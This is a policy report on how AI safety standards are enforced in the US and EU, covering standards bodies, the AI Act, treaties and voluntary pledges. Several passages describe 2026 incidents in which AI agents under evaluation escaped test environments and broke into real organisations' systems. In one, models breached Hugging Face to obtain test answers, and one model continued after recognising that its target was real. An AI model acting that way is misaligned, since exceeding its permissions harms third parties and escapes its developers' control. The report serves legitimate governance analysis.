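# Enforcement of international safety standards for advanced AI in the United States and the European Union

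## What it takes to enforce a safety standard

Enforcing a safety standard on advanced AI means using legal power to make developers test their models, secure them and reduce the risks they pose, and to penalise developers that refuse. As of 6 December 2026, no international body has this power. The European Union comes closest to a complete system. Its 2024 AI Act binds the developers of the most capable models, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The United States has no equivalent federal statute and relies on a few state laws, some older federal powers over trade and consumer protection, and the companies' own pledges. Of the state laws, California's draws the most attention, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices in implementing it to affect AI governance around the world.

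### Standard, commitment, duty

People in this field use "standard" loosely for three things with very different legal weight. One simple rule, for example, is to test a model's hacking ability only on machines with no route to the internet.

An engineering committee can write that rule into a technical standard, a document in which a standards body sets out how to do or measure something. The standard might specify how to separate the networks, which connections to check before a test begins and what logs to keep. Following it is voluntary, and those who do can pay an auditor to certify the result. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work, works the same way.

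A company can also promise the public that it will keep the rule, though no statute requires it to make this voluntary commitment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and limitations and to being open about its risk assessments. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally carries this information. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the card was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still had not published it. No authority could enforce the promise. OpenAI made a similar voluntary pledge on 16 September 2026, when it published reports on six cases of misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that it also introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems at that time. According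 to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the pledge covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. OpenAI chose these categories itself and can change them.

Only a legal duty can be enforced by an authority or a court. A statute may well require less than a good technical standard does, but a company that breaks the statute can face a penalty.

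A law can refer to a technical standard, or it can turn a company's promises into legal duties by requiring the company to keep them. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for "loss of control" dangers. If OpenAI had only made a voluntary promise, this would have been an embarrassment. But California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the group could argue that OpenAI may have broken the law, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

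### The six elements of enforcement

Enforcing a statutory duty requires six elements, and a company that does not want to comply will look for whichever one is missing.

1. The duty must be precise enough for an outsider to tell when a company has broken it. "Develop AI responsibly" fails this test and "report a serious incident within 15 days" passes it. Precision has a price, though: whatever falls just outside the wording is lawful.
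2. The law must name an addressee. Several companies may have a hand in one model: the company that trains it, the company that builds a product on it, the contractor that runs the tests.
3. Some body must have competence, which in law means authority over the matter and not skill in it. A public laboratory may understand a model better than any regulator does and still have no right to give its developer an order.
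4. That body needs a way to get information. Nearly all the evidence about an advanced model sits on the developer's own computers, so the authority has to be able to demand documents or inspect the model, with a penalty for false or missing answers.
5. There must be a sanction, such as a fine or an order to withdraw the product, and it must cost the company more than compliance would.
6. A court must be able to review the decision. Review protects the company against a mistaken or arbitrary order. It also settles what the wording of the duty means, and it gives the authority a judgment to execute if the company still will not move.

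Ordinary product safety law shows how enforcement can fail when just one of these elements is missing. For two decades, an EU directive required producers to sell only safe consumer goods. National authorities could test a baby's cot, national law set the penalties, and both sides could go to court. Then parents began to order cots through online marketplaces, directly from sellers outside the EU. When such a cot turned out to be dangerous, an authority could ask the marketplace to take down the listing. But although the other five elements were in place, the authority often had no addressee within reach to fine or to order to recall the cots already sold. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to sellers since December 2024, closes this gap by barring such goods from the market unless a business established in the EU takes responsibility for them.

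In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed the readiness of 24 countries to govern advanced AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most of the countries were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in verification, compliance and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Many governments have therefore set up a body before giving it a dependable way to learn about incidents. The assessment covers arrangements that governments have made public, which may work better or worse in practice than they appear to.

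### Frontier models and who builds them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer medical questions or, with the right tools, run as an agent that carries out a long task with little supervision. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary today.

Few companies can build an advanced AI model, because training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months in data centres that cost billions of dollars. Most of the companies that can are American, and the most important here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Chinese developers also publish strong models, although US export controls limit their access to the best chips. The EU has a statute, but the companies it most needs to reach are based in the United States, which has no equivalent federal statute. The EU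 therefore requires developers from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it, much like its rule for cots.

A law also has to say which models it covers, and most legislators have drawn the line by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training the model. For the usual kind of language model there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

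Training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For each token, running the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and below the 10^26 threshold in California's law.

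Compute is a practical threshold because developers can calculate it before training starts and document it afterwards. It also spares universities and small firms without a special exemption, because large training runs are too expensive for them. Legislators care about capability rather than compute itself, but nobody can measure capability until the model exists, and even then testers may disagree.

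Still, compute is only a proxy for capability. Better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, and what a model can do depends partly on the tools and permissions its operator gives it. Qiao and colleagues therefore define frontier AI by capability, without a fixed compute threshold, and include agents built on a model in the definition. This definition works for a study, but a company's lawyers could not use it to determine the day the company's duties begin.

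In the EU, the Commission holds the formal powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, while its AI Office does the day-to-day supervision. National authorities in the member states oversee most other uses of AI. In the US, the Commerce Department runs most export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and supports standards work but cannot impose penalties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues unfair and deceptive business practices in most industries, and state attorneys general can sue companies under state law. Non-governmental organisations write the technical standards. ISO and IEC jointly write international AI standards, and their European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC, whose work includes standards requested by the Commission.

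### The incidents of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had accessed some of its internal datasets and several credentials. An autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model the agents used, had found no tampering with the public models on its site, and had reported the attack to law enforcement.

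Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents ran on its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The company had been testing how well the models could hack, and for the test it had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such work. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other evaluations. In its first post, OpenAI had credited its security team with discovering the anomalous activity internally. But according to Fortune's (2026) account of the technical report that followed in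 August, OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after the event.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on 23 July. On 30 July it announced that three different Claude models had each entered the systems of a different outside organisation, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. By then Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The tests ran in an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside testing company. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had internet access, although the models had been told they did not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) therefore classes the episode as closer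 to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, that is, of its training to act as its developer intends. The facts support much of that reading but not all of it, because by Anthropic's own account one model carried on after recognising that its target was real.

On 5 August Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had also broken into a third party's system during a test. On 18 September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also in tests that Irregular ran. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular said it had notified the developers in late July, so the public waited about seven weeks for the last of the four companies to disclose its case. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the Irregular cases were largely one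 fault at one supplier, and are better evidence of how the companies manage contractors than of what their models can do. That is fair for the Irregular cases, but it leaves out the Hugging Face case, in which the models found a way out of OpenAI's own test environment even though it gave them no direct internet access.

Nearly everything in this account comes from the companies themselves, or from a victim that happened to notice. Officials asked for more. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive on 7 August to express "serious concern", though a letter from one senator does not oblige a company to reply. California said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The state's attorney general still subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California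 attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and California sued the company on 16 November (Los Angeles Times). In Brussels, the AI Office reportedly decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, and sent both companies formal requests for information (Constantin, October 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

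A company may receive much the same questions in a senator's letter, a subpoena or a formal request from the European Union, but the consequences of refusing to answer differ. Who could compel OpenAI and Anthropic to answer, and under which law?

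## Standards bodies and how a technical standard gains legal force

The organisations that write AI standards cannot hold companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic to account themselves, because they have no inspectors and no power to fine. Their work matters to enforcement when a legislature, a government buyer or a court adopts a standard as its measure of good practice. A company that departs from the standard may then have to justify itself to a body that has power over it.

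### Who writes AI standards

The main international body is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee that ISO and IEC set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and ANSI in the United States, and each has one vote whatever the size of its country's AI industry. Experts employed by companies do much of the drafting. SC 42 can publish a standard on terminology, risk management or testing, but no country has to adopt it. Independent auditors, rather than ISO itself, certify companies against ISO standards.

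CEN and CENELEC run the European equivalent, a joint committee called JTC 21. Their members do have to adopt each European standard as a national one and withdraw any conflicting national standard. JTC 21 may adopt a text from SC 42 or write its own, but it can produce a harmonised standard only when the Commission requests one.

The central public body in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science, which does not regulate. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides a company's work on AI risk into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). A profile published in July 2024, also voluntary, applies the framework to generative AI.

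CAISI, which is part of NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative encourages industry to write standards for agents, supports open protocols for connecting them to other software, and funds research on their security and identity, meaning how an online service can reliably tell which agent is connecting and on whose behalf. This research is relevant to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents entered accounts using exposed credentials they had found.

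In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a study funded by Google's charitable arm, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards. They argue that firms no longer know which ones to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. When a law or contract names one standard, the companies it binds know which to follow.

### Routes from standard to legal force

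In the EU, a technical standard for AI gains legal force mainly through the presumption of conformity in Article 40 of the AI Act. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard, JTC 21 drafts it, and the national bodies comment and vote. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the text against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

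A company may still comply in some other way, but it must show that its own method is good enough. Suppose a harmonised standard contained the rule about testing hacking ability only on machines with no route to the internet. A developer that followed it could give the authority its connection checks and logs, and the authority would have to find a fault in them or show that the standard did not cover the point in dispute.

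Some European Union product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, covering all the Act's requirements for such systems. Otherwise it has to bring in an outside assessor. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe, including Mistral and Helsing, and call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act.

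A legislature or regulator can also make a standard binding by citing it in law. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's regulation on full-size cribs incorporates ASTM F1169, a standard written by a private body, so selling a crib that fails it is illegal. California's SB 53, by contrast, names no particular standard. It requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice, but lets them choose which ones.

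In some US states, following a standard can serve as a defence. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take "reasonable care" when they used AI for important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a company could demonstrate that care with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced the act before its main duties took effect, and the new version applies from 1 January 2027. It drops both the defences and the duty to run a risk management programme, according to *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. The firm thinks companies lose less than they might fear, because the new duties are clear enough to need fewer defences. That seems right, because judging whether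 a company was careless requires some outside measure of care, whereas checking whether it sent a notice within 30 days does not.

Texas still has a defence of this kind. Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, a company is not liable if it both discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The act cites the "most recent version" of the profile, so NIST can change the content of the defence without a vote in the Texas legislature. The act has little bearing on frontier safety, however, because its main prohibitions concern systems built with harmful intent, such as to incite people to commit crimes, and the attorney general cannot collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

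A buyer can make a standard binding by writing it into a contract. The US Defense Department requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, a list of security requirements that binds nobody by itself. In March 2025 one contractor, MORSECORP, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the Justice Department's allegations that it had claimed payment without meeting contractual cybersecurity requirements. A government could make similar demands of the AI companies it buys from, although a company could avoid them by giving up the sale.

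A private contract can also give a technical standard legal force. A contract that required proof of isolation before each test might have prevented the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and would have given one company a claim against the other. It would not normally have given a claim to the three organisations whose systems Claude entered, because they were not parties to it.

Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. In 2002 Peru used the article to defeat an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, when an international food standard allowed the name for others. A country could in principle use it to challenge an AI rule that ignored an ISO/IEC standard. But the agreement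 covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. Only governments can bring such a case, and winning it would change the regulation without penalising any developer.

### Harmonised standards as part of EU law

Private organisations write and sell harmonised standards, yet these standards shift the burden of proof in public law. The EU Court of Justice has twice had to rule on their legal status.

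The earlier case, James Elliott Construction (C-613/14), concerned a youth centre in Dublin. The builder sued its supplier because the crushed stone it had used contained pyrite, which swelled and damaged the building. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret a text that a private body had written. In October 2016 the Court held that it could. The standard was part of EU law because the Commission had requested it, supervised the process and published the reference. But the Court held that the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the stone was good enough under the contract. Following a harmonised standard may therefore not protect an AI company from private lawsuits.

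In Public.Resource.Org (C-588/21 P), two non-profit groups asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' copyright. In March 2024 the Court overturned the refusal because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, and this interest outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests. A US federal appeals court had reached a similar result on different grounds in 2023, holding that it was fair use for Public.Resource.Org, one of the two groups, to post standards incorporated into law.

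After these rulings, anyone can ask the Commission for a copy of a harmonised AI standard, and courts can settle what it means. The Court did not abolish copyright, and standards bodies still sell their texts. The rulings also do not give the public a say in the drafting. The European Ombudsman has handled a complaint from a group that had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of expertise on JTC 21. Such questions matter more once the committee's work counts as law, because its members are unelected and many work for companies that will have to comply.

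### The AI Act standards in late 2026

The AI Act standards are for high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists seven main standards.

| Standard | Subject | AI Act article |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
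| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12–14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | 10 |

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. By early 2026, only the quality management standard had completed its public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. The other six were still working drafts.

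CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional package of measures" that their technical boards adopted in October 2025 to speed up the work. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of making the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The bodies could also publish those drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote, as Nannini and colleagues explain. Skipping the usual final vote saves time but removes a chance for national bodies to object. At a JTC 21 meeting in November 2025, the Commission again pressed for the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

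EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), dated 30 July, already called it the first harmonised standard and announced that it "changes everything". But the standard did not yet carry a presumption of conformity, which depends on the citation in the Official Journal that came eleven weeks later.

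Lawyers could still dispute whether the presumption of conformity covers the duty to have a quality management system. Article 40 attaches the presumption to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15, but that duty is in Article 17. The July 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for both groups of provisions, which supports the wider reading.

Late standards have also helped to push back the law's own deadlines. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them, and therefore their enforcement, by sixteen months to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its recitals give the late standards as one reason, alongside the late appointment of national authorities.

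None of the seven standards covers frontier models as such. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the requirements for high-risk systems, and *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation that the Council of the European Union circulated to member states, describes the same purpose. Article 40 would also allow harmonised standards for general-purpose models. For now the Code of Practice serves in their place, but the recitals to Regulation 2026/1744 make clear that following it gives no presumption of conformity.

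The standards can apply to a frontier model indirectly, when a company builds a high-risk system on it, such as a recruitment agent that ranks job applicants. Nannini and colleagues expect the cybersecurity standard to cover the risks of letting agents use outside tools, including where to place controls on what an agent may do. They also report that the main security research on attacks against agents came too late for the drafters to use, and they cite a prediction by the Future Society, a non-profit, that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The cybersecurity standard would not have covered OpenAI's hacking test anyway, because testing a model's hacking skill is not on the high-risk list.

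### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

AI companies advertise ISO/IEC 42001 more often than any other standard. To conform, a company must set a policy for its AI work, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company may leave some out if it gives reasons. An outside auditor checks that the company has this management system and follows it.

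The standard lets each company decide how much risk it will accept from a model, with no upper limit. The auditor does not test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Two companies could therefore hold the same certificate even if one would release a model that the other would withhold.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Its models still entered three outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026. A well-run management system can sometimes fail, and the standard expects the company to investigate and correct its procedures when that happens, so the incidents do not show that the auditors made a mistake. But a regulator would have learned little from the certificate about whether those tests were safe.

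The certificate does not prove compliance with the AI Act's rules on quality management either. BSI (2026) told a webinar in July that existing management standards do not match the duties listed in Article 17. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 contains nothing on a strategy for complying with the Act. BSI sells standards and certification, so it has a commercial interest in the new standard, EN 18286, but the gap is real because ISO wrote its standard for organisations worldwide rather than for one statute. Companies can reuse some of their work, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* refers certified firms to a mapping between the Act's obligations and their existing systems. But EN 18286 is also a standard for managing a company, and following it does not show that a model is safe either.

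### Can a standard measure dangerous capabilities?

A standard for the model itself would have to specify how to test for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping to design a pathogen. Some specialists think it is too early to write one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *We Need a Science of Evals* (2024) that such testing was not yet rigorous enough for the decisions people wanted to base on it.

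There are good grounds for this view. A model that fails a hacking task on one attempt may succeed with better tools or a hundred attempts, so a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. There is also no agreed way to translate a score into a probability of real harm. Tests go out of date quickly, too. CEN and CENELEC published their first AI Act standard more than three years after the Commission's original request in 2023, and in that time a hard test can become one that every new model passes.

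A bad test would be worse than no test, because a developer that passed it could claim the presumption of conformity and leave the Commission to prove that the model was dangerous anyway. Harmonised standards are also open to the public, so developers could train their models on any test questions printed in them.

Those who favour early standards reply that a standard can specify how to test and report without setting a pass mark. It could require developers to record which tools the model had, how many attempts it made and how much computing power the testers used, while a public laboratory kept the questions secret. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on running and reporting automated benchmark tests is a step in this direction. Faveri and colleagues, who studied earlier technologies including nanotechnology, recommend establishing definitions and measurement standards early. Qiao and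 colleagues want governments to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and open to review. Until there is a common method, each developer chooses its own, and an outsider cannot tell whether one model scored lower than another because it was safer or because its developer tested it less thoroughly.

The objection is strong against a harmonised standard with a pass mark, but much weaker against common rules for running and reporting tests. It hardly applies to containment, which means keeping a model inside its test environment, because an engineer can check whether a machine has a route to the internet without knowing how capable the model is. The check would have to include indirect routes, since OpenAI's models got out of an environment that gave them no direct internet access.

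## International commitments and treaties on AI safety

No international agreement yet places a legal duty on AI developers, though developers have signed several voluntary commitments. The only treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, creates duties for states and was not yet in force on 6 December 2026.

| Instrument | Who has accepted it | Main undertaking | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
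| Hiroshima code of conduct (October 2023) | Any developer that chooses to | Eleven actions, such as testing models before release | Nobody; the OECD publishes developers' own reports |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, May 2024) | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework and keep to it | Nobody |
| International network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Nine states and the EU | Develop testing methods together | Nobody |
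| Council of Europe convention (September 2024) | The EU has ratified; 20 states have only signed | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A conference of the parties themselves |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | States and companies | Disclose risks, be able to shut models down, share warnings | Nobody |

### Company promises from Seoul and Hiroshima

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which the company would consider risk intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. This promise goes further than California's SB 53, which sets no limit on risk, but each company chooses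 its own thresholds.

In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The eight signatories missing from its count were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

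The summit did not prompt all twelve frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before they signed. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in early February 2025, days before the deadline. They apparently responded to the deadline and some publicity, without any threat of a penalty. xAI published only a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Nobody had the authority to do anything about the delay, or about the eight companies that METR did not list.

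All four developers whose models broke into outside systems in 2026 had signed the Seoul commitments. It is unclear whether they breached them, because the commitments call for risk assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, but contain no rule about isolating a model under test. Measured against the six elements of enforcement, the duty is too vague for an outsider to identify a breach, and no body has the authority to look for one.

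The G7 countries agreed the Hiroshima code seven months before the Seoul commitments. Its eleven actions cover similar ground, including testing, security and public reporting, and any organisation that develops advanced AI may follow it. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, added a reporting scheme in which developers answer a common questionnaire about their practices and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI. The common questions make developers easier to compare, but the answers are self-reported and the OECD does not carry out inspections.

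### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together public bodies that study and test advanced models. Its founding members in 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It adopted its current name, which drops the word "safety", in December 2025. In its first joint exercise, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see how much differences in method changed the scores. A technical standard for testing would need this kind of work.

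Joining the network gives an institute no power over companies. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, test unreleased models with the developers' consent. The EU's member, the AI Office, does have power over companies, but that power comes from the AI Act.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines the rules of 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by its definition. Almost every evaluation body it covers also lacks the power to act on its findings. The institutes have trouble containing the models they test, too. According to the same paper, Britain's institute recorded 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The network has no binding rule on how its members should isolate a model, just as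 Seoul had none for companies.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting, partly by video, at which governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. Canada described the declaration as open to new endorsements, which may explain the added states but does not explain why Sakana AI is missing.

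The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Google and Meta do not seem to object to pledges in general, since six weeks earlier both had signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits. The European Union is not listed as a signatory to either.

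The developers' promise on outside testing is the weakest part of the declaration. They promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The declaration does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so the developer decides. The reference to existing practices weakens the promise further, because a company that currently admits no outside evaluators could argue that continuing to exclude them is consistent with those practices.

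Developers also commit, without any such qualifier, to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This would cover models under test, like those that escaped in the summer. But a shutdown mechanism helps only if the developer notices the problem, and OpenAI reportedly took a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face.

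The declaration also leaves governments considerable discretion. Together with the companies, they commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under independent third-party evaluation, but this requires nothing in a country whose authorities have established or recognised no standard. On incidents, the signatories only recognise the value of sharing timely information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and they set no deadline. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text omits the word from that passage. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and this is hard to dispute on outside testing and incident reporting.

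### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its convention is the only treaty devoted to AI in general. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and some of its provisions overlap with frontier safety, though catastrophic risk is not its main subject. Under Article 16, each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to those three interests. The measures must include testing before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate".

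#### Signature and entry into force

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 to its member states, the EU and the eleven other states that had helped to draft it, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Other states, including China, can join only once the convention is in force and the parties unanimously agree to invite them. The treaty therefore cannot currently impose obligations on China, or on Chinese developers through the Chinese state.

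Signing shows that a state intends to join. To become bound, it must ratify, which means formally consenting after any approval its constitution requires. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

By 23 October 2026 it had one. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that the EU signed on the opening day and ratified on 15 May 2026. The United States also signed on the opening day but has not ratified. Nor have the 19 other signatory states:

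- **Council of Europe members:** Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.
- **Other states:** Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay.

The EU's ratification does not count towards the three required from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so those three ratifications will probably have to come from the first group on the list. If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

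#### Private companies

A party must apply the convention to its own public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, it can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time.

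Norway has chosen to apply the obligations directly, and Ukraine to take other measures. The EU will apply them through the AI Act to anyone who places AI systems on the EU market, makes them available or uses them there. The database shows no declaration from the United States, which could still make one when ratifying.

The second option can require very little of a party. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) accepts that a party need not pass new legislation and may use voluntary measures. A government could arguably meet a binding treaty duty by pointing to its companies' pledges. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and pledges that companies did not keep would be a poor way to address a risk, but the drafters plainly meant to allow voluntary measures.

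The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had always held that an AI treaty should cover private actors. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, by the advocacy group CAIDP, reports that PACE regretted the compromise, under which the treaty does not cover companies and public bodies "to an equal extent".

#### National security and research

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. According to the explanatory report, this exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activities, so it can cover a company working for an intelligence agency. The activities must still comply with other international law, including human rights treaties. If a model also has civilian uses, the convention still covers those uses. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

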